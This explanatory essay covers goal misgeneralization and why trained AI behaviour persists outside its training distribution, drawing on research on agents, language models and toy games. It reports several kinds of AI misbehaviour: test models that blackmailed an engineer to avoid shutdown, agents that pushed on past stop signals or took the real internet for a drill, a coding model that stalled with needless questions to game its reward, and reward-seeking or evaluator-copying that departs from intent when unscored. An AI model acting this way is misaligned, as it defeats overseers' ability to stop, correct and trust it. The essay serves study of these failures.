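# Why trained behaviour continues outside the conditions it was trained for

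## Training, deployment and what would make a system stop

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts the system over many examples until its outputs score well. These examples cover a limited range of situations. When people use the system outside that range, it keeps acting, mostly in the ways that scored well in training. People usually want this, because a system that could only repeat its examples would be of little use. But trained behaviour also continues where it is no longer appropriate. For example, a coding agent may keep attempting a repair that its permissions don't allow, or a chatbot trained to be helpful may answer a question it should decline. Researchers in AI safety want to know why this happens and what would make a system stop or ask how to proceed.

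### How training works and when it ends

Most current systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of layers of simple connected units. A network's *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Nobody writes the weights by hand. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts them to improve performance (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

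Developers train a language model in stages. In *pre-training*, the network predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. After weeks or months of training on billions or trillions of examples, the developers have a base model with broad knowledge but no particular habit of assisting anyone. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as transcripts in which an assistant answers well. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts and receives a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automated check, such as whether a program gives the right result.

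After training, the weights normally stay fixed. *SoftModel* (2026), a paper on networks that keep growing while in use, describes the usual arrangement as two phases, one in which training updates the weights and one in which they are held constant. In the second phase, no score changes how the system behaves. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. It may solve a hard request today and start from zero when the same request comes back tomorrow, as *Learning on the Job* points out (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026).

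A system in use can receive reward and correction only if someone builds a mechanism to deliver them. Tablan and his co-authors, who work for a company that makes such a mechanism, left an agent's weights unchanged and gave it an external memory of written rules drawn from feedback after each task. One model's success rate on a set of banking tasks rose to 2.6 times the baseline when the memory included corrections of its failures. Cursor also updates the weights of its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions into reward and ships new weights as often as every five hours. But a system trained this way learns only from what the reward measures. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had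 not written. Its rate of edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

A user can type "no, stop that" to a model with fixed weights, and the model may well comply. The model receives the words as input and is not retrained by them. Its response depends on how earlier training made it respond to similar words.

### A tidying robot in the wrong room

Suppose a company trains a robot to tidy living rooms. In each practice run, the robot faces a messy room and earns points for every object it puts back in its place. The rooms it practises in, and how often each kind appears, make up the *training distribution*. Many have toys and cups on the floor, a few have a sleeping dog, and none has a body. The *training objective* is the score that training raises, which here is the robot's points. Training produces a *policy*, the learned mapping from what the system observes to what it does. The robot's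 policy maps camera images to movements.

Suppose someone commits a crime in the living room, and the police tape off the door and set numbered markers beside a broken glass. The robot now faces a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations it was trained in and those it is used in. The taped room is *out of distribution*, meaning that training did not cover it (people also use the term for situations that training covered very rarely). The robot rolls under the tape, throws away the glass, wipes the floor and puts the markers on a shelf, which would earn it a high score by the measure used in training.

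The robot's behaviour appears to aim at a clear floor, and that apparent aim is its *learned goal*. Its owners wanted something harder to state, roughly a room in the condition that the people concerned with it need. The two went together in every practice room, so the clear floor was a *proxy*, something that accompanies the intended goal in training but may not accompany it elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) says a system goes wrong like this only if the training environment lacks diversity, or a proxy correlates with the intended objective in training but not in use, or both. These conditions are hardly distinct for the robot, because adding a few taped rooms to its training, with points for leaving them alone, would have made the training more diverse and broken the correlation.

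The shift from training to deployment can be as ordinary as giving a chat model tools. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the training meant to make them harmless consisted of chat without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. But in fictional test scenarios where models could act through tools, models from across the industry sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude's misbehaviour largely to the lack of harmlessness training for such situations. In one of their experiments, they varied the background instructions in the existing training conversations and added descriptions of tools that were of no use for the request. Training on these modified conversations substantially reduced the misbehaviour.

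Developers train coding agents mainly in simulated environments, and Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. This weakness matters because the person is often the one who would tell the agent to stop.

### Floundering, and doing the wrong thing well

The robot might have failed differently, by catching a wheel in the tape and spinning on the spot until its battery ran out. That would be a capability failure, in which the policy acts incompetently outside its training distribution. The robot that wipes up the evidence shows *goal misgeneralization*, which is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations even though the training feedback was correct.

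Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in the same agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world, and it did so by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, it navigated the obstacles as well as before but followed the partner and kept incurring penalties. Its score ended well below zero, while an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored zero or one.

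The last part of the one-line definition, about correct feedback, separates goal misgeneralization from a badly chosen score. If the company had rewarded its robot for every object out of the camera's sight, and the robot had shoved everything under the sofa, the objective would have been at fault. In the sphere world, the reward was correct throughout. It was also correct in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where an agent that had always found a coin at the end of a level still ran to the end after the researchers moved the coin.

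The distinction between a capability failure and a wrong goal matters partly because making a system more capable usually fixes the first but can worsen the second. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about systems that plan with an internal model of the world. If such a system's estimate of what is worth achieving is wrong, a more accurate model of the world lets it plan more competently toward the wrong outcome.

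Goal misgeneralization is not always easy to distinguish from a failure of capability. Shah and colleagues require that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, and they provisionally count it as capable if a prompt or a little extra training would quickly get it to perform. The robot's wiping therefore counts as goal misgeneralization if a handful of examples would teach it to back out of taped rooms. But if its cameras cannot resolve the tape at all, the failure is at least partly one of capability, even if the robot wipes neatly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) raises a similar doubt about some of the examples with language models, which may be due to a flawed score or to incapacity.

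None of this assumes that the robot wants a clear floor. Shah et al. define a goal as a task that the system's behaviour can be viewed as solving, which requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. This definition leaves open what goes on inside the network, but it is enough to predict what happens to the broken glass. The 2023 review similarly argues in a footnote that capable systems that behave as though they had the wrong goal are misaligned for practical purposes, whatever their internal representations turn out to be.

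### Stop signals and stopping rules

To leave the taped room alone, the robot would need both a *stop signal* and a *stopping rule*. A stop signal is information that the system should end, pause or hand over its activity, such as the tape or an officer saying "leave that". It can also come from the system's own estimates, such as a low score on an internal measure of how familiar the scene is. A stopping rule is a learned disposition to act on such a signal. Unless training has linked tape, or unfamiliar scenes in general, to backing out, the robot will treat the tape as another object to clear from the floor.

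A stopping rule in this sense is part of the policy and has to be learned in training. It differs from an off switch, which works whatever the policy is like, whether someone cuts the power or a program outside the model ends the run after a set number of steps. Developers do try to train such a rule into their models. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic intends its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask that Claude not undermine people with the proper authority when they instruct it to stop an action. They also call the company's training methods "imperfect and imprecise", so their text is better evidence of what Anthropic wants than of what a given model will do.

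Learning to do a task well does not seem to teach a system when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compares agents' accuracy on tasks they should carry out with their accuracy on tasks where they should abstain, meaning decline because the request cannot or should not be met. Averaged over the benchmark, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on acting than on abstaining. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with 91.7% on acting and 43.6% on abstaining. A low abstention score does not show whether the agent missed the reason to abstain or noticed it and went ahead anyway.

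The system can fail here in three ways. They look the same from outside, because the floor gets wiped in each case, but they need different repairs.

The system may not detect the signal. If the robot's vision system classifies the tape as a long piece of litter, the robot won't apply any rule it has for crime scenes, however good the rule is. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes something similar in agents that lacked a capability their task required. They often carried on anyway, and a run that went on to fail used two to five times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes) as one that stopped early.

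A system may also detect the signal but have no rule for acting on it. If asked what it sees, this robot will correctly label the room a crime scene, but it will still tidy it. Continuing after the available evidence shows that the task cannot be completed as permitted is called *over-persistence*, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found a good deal of it in coding agents. Where a task needed outside help, 98.6% of runs gathered enough evidence to show this, yet 33.5% still continued until their budget ran out. The study fixed in advance what counted as enough evidence, so the 98.6% figure measures what the runs turned up, not whether the model recognised what it meant. Some of the runs that continued may therefore be cases of an undetected signal. The same uncertainty applies to the sphere-following agent. Its observations included its past rewards and penalties, but its behaviour alone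 cannot settle whether the policy registered them.

The third possibility is that the system explains the signal away. It detects the tape and has a rule about tape, but it settles on an explanation under which the rule does not apply. Perhaps the tape is left over from a Halloween party, or the company is running a drill. Only a system that can form such explanations can fail this way, so the problem affects language models more than small agents. Developers train and test models in staged settings all the time, and Askell and Carlsmith warn that training environments "can sometimes be difficult to tell apart from real usage". A model that has met thousands of staged scenes therefore has some grounds for taking the next one as staged, and in incidents during 2026 agents treated the real internet as part of an exercise. A stronger signal may not help much, because the system can explain it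 the same way, taking more tape to mean a more realistic drill.

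## Why training data cannot settle what a system does elsewhere

The tidying robot never practised in a taped room, so its training score did not depend on what it would do in one. The same holds for any system that learns from a score, because the score adds up only what the system does in training.

### The objective is an average

Suppose training draws situations at random, and situation s comes up with probability p(s). Let R(π, s) be the reward that a policy π earns on average in situation s. The training objective is then

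J(π) = Σ p(s) × R(π, s),

where the sum runs over all situations. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the standard objective of reinforcement learning in this form. Their situations are *levels*, meaning different layouts of the same game.

A situation that never comes up in training has a probability of zero, so its term drops out of the sum. Two policies that act identically in every situation sampled in training therefore have the same J. They also receive the same corrections, because each correction depends on what the policy did in a sampled situation and what reward followed. If one policy would tidy taped rooms and the other would back out of them, further practice in ordinary living rooms would still give both the same feedback, however long it went on.

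The usual test of a finished system does not settle this either, because the examples developers hold out of training to check it on normally come from the training distribution too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on such a check. It documents such predictors behaving very differently in deployment, in fields from medical imaging to genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) says that the usual objective leaves performance outside the training domain open by definition, because it measures error on data from within that domain.

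### Two policies and a coin

An agent in a video game runs through a level and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In every training level, the coin is at the right-hand end. One policy heads for the coin wherever it is, and another runs right until the level ends. Both earn 10 points on every training level, so J is 10 for both.

Suppose the developers move the coin in 2% of the levels to a spot that an agent running right will miss. The policy that heads for the coin still averages 10. The policy that runs right averages 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 9.8. The two policies differ by 0.2 points on the objective, although they differ by 10 on the levels with a moved coin.

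Training can pick up a difference of 0.2 points per level, but the signal is weak. If each update uses 50 levels, about 36% of updates will include no moved coin (0.98 to the power of 50). Other flaws may also lower the average score more. An agent that falls into a pit on 5% of levels loses an average of 0.5 points per level, so learning to jump over pits raises the average by more than twice as much as learning to follow the coin. If the developers stop training once the average reaches 9.7, they may end up with either policy.

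Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and they call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is ideal for the proxy does badly there by the intended goal. α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and ε is the margin by which training may fall short of the best possible average reward. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and fails at the intended goal. If a share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing and the policy can lose more than C on each, its average reward there falls short of the best possible by more than β × C. In the coin game, α is 0.02, and running right lowers the rescaled average by exactly 0.02. Training that ends within 0.02 of the optimum may therefore produce an agent that runs right, and that agent gets no reward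 if every coin has moved in deployment.

The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. The share of distinguishing levels needed to prevent the failure has to be found by experiment. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' own experiments, it was about 10% in two maze games and about 1% in a third. In an earlier experiment with a coin game, 2% was enough.

Rare levels have little effect on training only because the objective is an average over levels. The same paper proves that minimising the policy's worst shortfall over all the available levels removes the problem. A policy within ε of the ideal on that measure comes within ε of the best possible average on any mixture of those levels. But this works only if the developers can produce the distinguishing levels and reward the agent correctly in them.

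### When an environment fits two goals

If no coins are moved during training, the coin game is an example of what *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let U be the training objective and V some other objective. A training environment is ambiguous between U and V if, under every distribution used in training, exactly the same policies are optimal for U and V. V *substantially diverges* from U if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for V does very poorly by U. Moving all the coins gives such a distribution.

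One lemma on goal misgeneralization assumes a training method that may output any agent that is optimal for a goal U on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent goal V, the method may output an agent that misgeneralizes by competently pursuing V under new distributions.

The proof uses an agent that is optimal for V under every distribution, in training and outside it. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U throughout training, so the method may output it. Under the distribution where U and V diverge, the agent still optimises V and performs very poorly on U.

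The proof uses only half of the definition of ambiguity, namely that every policy optimal for V is also optimal for U. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this condition to define a level where the two goals cannot be told apart. So a proxy may be stricter than the intended goal and still go uncorrected. For example, if the intended goal allows any route to the coin, an agent that always takes the upper route loses no reward.

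The lemma makes two strong assumptions: that the agent is exactly optimal on the training distributions, and that the training method is indifferent between optimal agents. Real agents are seldom exactly optimal, although the theorem about α and ε also covers nearly optimal agents. Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by the developers' ignorance, meaning that the method may return either agent as far as the developers know. In practice, a network's design and starting weights make some policies easier to reach than others, and a developer who understood these tendencies well could rule some policies out. The conclusion is also arguably close to the assumption, since a method that may return any optimal agent may obviously return a bad one, but the lemma adds a condition for when a bad agent is among the optimal ones. It establishes only that training "may" produce that agent,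 without giving a probability.

Developers can resolve the ambiguity in the coin game by moving some coins, but some ambiguities involve cases that people cannot label. Friedl and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. The rules "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would conclude" then agree on every training example. They differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot, which the engineer therefore cannot label correctly. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator is always right in training but would err somewhere outside it, an indifferent training method may produce an agent that copies the evaluator's judgement instead of reporting its own. If the evaluator already makes predictable mistakes in training, every optimal agent copies the evaluator.

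### Selection among existing policies

When the reward is the same for two policies, something else has to decide between them. One candidate is what the model already tended to do before the rewards began. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, study this by treating a language model as a mixture of N policies:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + … + w_N π_N(y | x).

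Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and πᵢ(y | x) is the probability of that response under policy i. Each wᵢ is the share of policy i, and the shares add up to 1. The model behaves as if it picked a policy at random, in proportion to the shares, and then responded as that policy would. Each policy is conditional, so it may behave well on one kind of prompt and badly on another. Reinforcement learning may change the shares without changing the policies, which Barzdukas and colleagues call *policy selection*.

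Their Proposition 2.1 works out what happens if the shares are all that training can change. An adjustable number ηᵢ sets each share through the formula wᵢ = e^ηᵢ / Σ e^ηⱼ, which keeps every share positive. Let rᵢ be the average training reward of policy i and r̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. When training moves steadily in the direction that raises reward fastest, each ηᵢ changes at the rate

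wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄).

Two results follow if the policies do not all earn the same reward. The first is *concentration*, in which the share of every policy that earns less than the best one shrinks towards zero. The second is *amplification*, in which the policy that started with the larger share, among those that tie for the best reward, sees its lead grow.

Suppose that in the coin game, a mixture of policies gives a share of 0.5 to running right, 0.3 to heading for the coin, and 0.2 to standing still. The first two earn a reward of 10 and the third earns 0, so the average reward is 8. Each policy's adjustable number changes at a rate equal to its share times the difference between its reward and the average. The rate is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 for running right and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for heading for the coin. Running right therefore extends its initial lead over heading for the coin, even though both earn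 the same reward, while the share of standing still shrinks toward zero.

Amplification depends on the update rule. Barzdukas and colleagues note that the ratio between tied policies stays constant under an alternative rule called natural gradient ascent. But under either rule, the policy that starts ahead stays ahead. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also illustrates such "rich-get-richer" effects. It is part of the group's work on how a model's condition before reinforcement learning shapes the result.

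### Alice and Bob

Real training can change the policies as well as their shares, so Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on a small version of Google's Gemma 3 language model. They put each of 375 multiple-choice questions under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". For every labelled question, they wrote one response from a policy named Alice and one from a policy named Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each response opens with the policy's name to show which policy is active. After supervised fine-tuning on these 1,500 transcripts, the model used each name about half the time, and its accuracy was 0.40 under either label.

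The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma model's 0.65. Under label B, accuracy on the same questions fell from 0.40 to 0. When they trained on label B instead, the model came to respond as Bob, and accuracy under label A fell to 0.

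If Alice's share doubles, accuracy under label A should roughly double too, but 0.63 is somewhat less than double. The researchers traced the discrepancy to their accuracy test, which always took the model's most probable output and so exaggerated small imbalances in the starting mixture. In a preliminary run that sampled outputs at random, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

The training objective neither rewarded nor penalised what the model did under label B, but training still changed its behaviour there. Fine-tuning had linked refusing under B to answering under A, so rewarding the answers also produced refusals under B. The model could still answer the questions it refused, since they were the same ones it answered under A.

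The effect persisted when the researchers changed the set-up. In a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights), accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under the trained label and fell from 44% to 0% under the other. When the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of questions, rewarding correct answers on reading comprehension reduced accuracy on science questions from 36.5% to 0%. They also replaced the names with languages, with one policy reasoning in English and the other in Chinese. Only the Chinese-reasoning policy answered under label B. Rewarding answers under that label raised the rate of Chinese reasoning under label A from 40% to 95%, although the reward did not depend on language. Correct answers under label A fell from 55% to 11%.

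Barzdukas and colleagues built all these models to fail, writing the refusals themselves and tying them to particular prompts. The experiments, which they describe as existence proofs, show that such a failure is possible but don't measure how often ordinary training produces one. They also found it difficult to combine the more realistic variations in a single experiment.

### Training on each new year

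Developers might try to deal with this through *online training*, which some researchers propose. Developers would keep updating a model on the tasks it has recently met in use. Cursor's frequent updates to Composer resemble this. To show how online training could fail, Barzdukas and colleagues replaced the letters with year labels from 2024 to 2027 and wrote three policies, Cutoff-2024, Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026. Each policy answers questions labelled up to and including the year in its name and refuses later ones.

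Most of the fine-tuning data was assigned to Cutoff-2024, and the model then followed it 78% of the time. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025, the model followed Cutoff-2025 81% of the time. After a further round on questions labelled 2026, it followed Cutoff-2026 96% of the time. Each round improved accuracy on the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at 0%.

The 0% was built into the design, because none of the three policies answers questions from 2027. Training that only selects among them cannot produce one that does. The network could have learned a different policy, such as learning from the 2025 questions to answer questions from any year, but it did not do so in two rounds of 500 training steps each.

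The worry behind the experiment is that a model might behave well on tasks from before its training cutoff but pursue other ends on later ones. Each update might only move the cutoff, so developers would see an improvement every time, but the model could still misbehave on the next year's tasks. Real tasks are seldom labelled with a year, so a model would have to work out the date from other clues. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that developers keep such clues out of prompts if this kind of failure proves likely.

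### More varied training

Adding varied situations to training rules out the proxies that those situations expose, as taped rooms would for the tidying robot. The goal of doing whatever will score well is harder to expose. As long as the reward is correct, a policy that works out what earns reward and does it will match the intended behaviour in every training situation, however varied those situations are. It can depart from the intended behaviour once nobody is scoring, or where the score is wrong.

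*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to ask when reinforcement learning favours such reward-seeking over behaviours that earn reward without any reasoning about it. In the model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough diversity, it can dominate by the end of training even if it was very improbable at the start. A plausible reason is that a habit suited to one environment may be useless in the next, while reasoning about reward can help in all of them. The essay offers this as a hypothesis about real training, which a toy model cannot confirm. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that such arguments can be tested.

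## Which learned goal carries over in small agents

The training objective does not determine what a system does outside its training distribution, but researchers can observe it. They have mostly used small agents in simple games. Such agents take little compute to train, so researchers can produce many of them, change one thing about the game and see which goal the agents' behaviour still serves.

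### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in 2021. Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a game in which it starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The agent received only the pixels on the screen and trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

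The 100,000 levels differed in almost everything except the position of the coin. The researchers therefore trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and higher percentages reduced it further, so even the weak signal from rare levels can add up over a long training run. The coin also had some effect on the original agent's behaviour. The researchers worked out how often an agent running right would miss an invisible coin, and the original agent missed the real one less often.

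The researchers described the behaviour as "run right", but other descriptions fit the training levels equally well. For example, the agent might have been heading for the wall that the coin always stood beside. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

However, the agent's "critic" had learned something about the wall. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains the critic along with the policy to estimate how much reward is still to come, and uses these estimates to evaluate the policy's actions. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall. In a test on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to the estimate. The same reward had thus produced two different proxies in one agent, and anyone who inspected only the critic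 would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

In a maze game, researchers trained a mouse to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained a series of agents, each with the cheese somewhere in a larger region around that corner. Performance in fully random mazes improved, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Heading for the top right remained a fairly good policy in all of these mazes, whereas running right can be useless when a coin is placed randomly.

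### Keys, shields and needless questions

The end of the level was where the coin happened to be. In other experiments, the agent learned to pursue something that did help with the intended goal, and kept pursuing it after it stopped helping.

Langosco and colleagues built a maze with keys and chests. Each chest takes one key to open, and the agent earns a reward only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent had a use for every key. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still gathered every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Occasionally, it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Keys may have been easier to learn about than chests because the agent came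 across them more often on the way to a reward.

Shah and colleagues produced a similar result without changing the rules or layout of the game. Their agent moved on a grid, gained a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. If it had picked up a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let it run for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

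The agent could see the whole grid, so its input showed that no monsters were left, and its training had rewarded apples but never shields. Yet a policy that always puts shields first does well in 25 steps, and training had given the agent little reason to abandon it. The agent collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes, but it still collected some apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen grids without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent. After the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

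The shield agent caused its own distribution shift by succeeding, and so did an agent that chopped trees. The tree-chopping agent kept learning throughout, with no separate test. It earned reward for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it chopped so poorly that any improvement raised its reward. Once it became good enough to clear the forest, it did so in most copies of the environment. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave trees standing when few remained. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the regrowth rate of an empty forest to zero. The agent still cut down every tree, and no further learning could bring them back.

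They found the same pattern in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with no reinforcement learning involved. They gave it a prompt with ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 by asking a person for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher performed well with one or three unknowns. With none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt told it to give the value once all the variables were known. This behaviour is consistent with a goal of asking at least one question before answering, which none of the examples contradicted.

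Shah and colleagues designed these cases to produce the failure, and they point out that such cases are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. The agent that followed a misleading partner through coloured spheres is better evidence, because it came from another group's work on learning by imitation. During training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order of the spheres. The agent got no explicit reward for following, but a side task trained it to predict the partner's relative position. This may have made the partner's movements easier to use than the agent's own record of rewards and penalties.

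### Telling a wrong goal from confusion

All these descriptions attribute a goal to an agent on the basis of how it moves. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test for when this is justified. It compares two explanations of the agent's path x through an environment. According to one, the path comes from an *agent*, meaning something that acts to obtain some reward R. According to the other, it comes from a *device*, meaning a fixed rule d that turns observations into actions without any goal. Since neither R nor d is known, the test averages over all the candidates:

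p_agent(x) = Σ p(x | R) × η(R)

p_device(x) = Σ p(x | d) × η(d)

Here p(x | R) is the probability of the path if the agent pursues R, and η(R) is the prior probability of R. The terms for devices work the same way. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns a low reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its paths. The same calculation gives a probability for each candidate R, so it also indicates which goal the behaviour serves.

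They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid, where the candidate goals were the accessible squares and a device was a rule that chose each move based on the type of cell ahead. One set of paths went straight to the square where the goal used to be. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that these paths came from an agent, the same as for paths that went to the correct square. The probability was only 0.07 for another set, which wandered at random unless it came across a memorised route. The researchers had written all the paths themselves, so the result shows that the definition separates clear cases. For a trained network in a complex game, it is hard to choose sensible starting probabilities for the goals, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

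The test also works only once the agent has moved. As a rule of thumb for predicting what an agent will learn, Langosco and colleagues suggested that agents tend to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because the proxies depend on simpler features or bring more frequent feedback. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) supports the point about simplicity. It uses a theorem about how training concentrates on some policies to predict that reinforcement learning moves from simple policies that fall well short of the best reward to complex ones that come closer. In a gridworld, the shortfall in reward dropped in sudden steps while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. If this holds more widely, an agent whose training ends early is more likely to be left with a simple proxy. But a person looking at the game may not easily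 tell what is simple for a network.

### Mazes with two objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. Their agents received images of 8 × 8 mazes, each containing a goal object. The object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes 12 possible goals. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

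For the test, the researchers put two objects in each maze and recorded which one, if either, the agent reached first within 200 steps. They added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran every agent 100 times on each pair. The 108 agents had never encountered two objects at once, and their training reward did not depend on how they would choose between them.

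The agents' choices were largely consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent using the Elo system that ranks chess players, in which the difference between two scores determines how often one object should be chosen over the other. Such scores can fit the data only if the choices are roughly consistent, so that an agent that usually picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. The researchers computed the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest, both for the 108 agents and for 190 others whose training mazes sometimes contained a second, unrewarded object. On average, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

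Agents generally favoured objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. This variation may help explain why Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more than shape in an earlier maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The two groups used different networks as well as different objects, and a preference between one colour and one shape evidently does not hold for all other pairs.

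An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses but kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained only on the red cross had no such preference. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents whose first goal lacked them. The second stage had no blue diamonds, so an agent lost nothing there by remaining ready to pursue one.

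When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier training also limited what the agent learned later. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red even more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. It could already find the new goal by its colour, so training put less pressure on it to learn the shape. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably, but the order made little difference when the goals had nothing in common.

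### Predicting preferences with ten numbers

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8-million-parameter network with ten adjustable numbers, called latent variables, and simulates how training would change them.

The model describes an object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1 and the rest are 0. The ten latent variables form another list, w. A table of weights S, the *saliency matrix*, converts them into a value for each feature, and the value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape:

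v = φ · Sw

Reaching no object has a value of 0. If there is one object in the maze, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability

P = e^v / (1 + e^v).

If there are two objects, a and b, the probability of reaching a is e^v_a / (1 + e^v_a + e^v_b). The model can therefore predict a choice between objects that never appeared together in training.

The next step is to simulate the training. Starting from the same small value for every entry of w, the model repeatedly adjusts w in the direction that most quickly raises

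J = P + τ × h(P),

where P is now the probability of reaching the training goal. The entropy h(P) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the number τ sets how much this counts. If J consisted of P alone, training would push the value of the goal up without limit. With the entropy term, each adjustment to w is proportional to

(1 − τv) × P × (1 − P) × Sᵀφ,

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. The adjustment shrinks to zero when v reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted value for τ is 0.698, which gives a final value of about 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

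The direction of the adjustment, Sᵀφ, depends only on the goal's features and on how S links them to other features. Training therefore makes the smallest change to w that raises the goal to its final value, which means it projects w onto the set of all lists that give the goal this value. A second stage of training starts from the w that the first stage produced and makes the smallest change that gives the new goal its final value.

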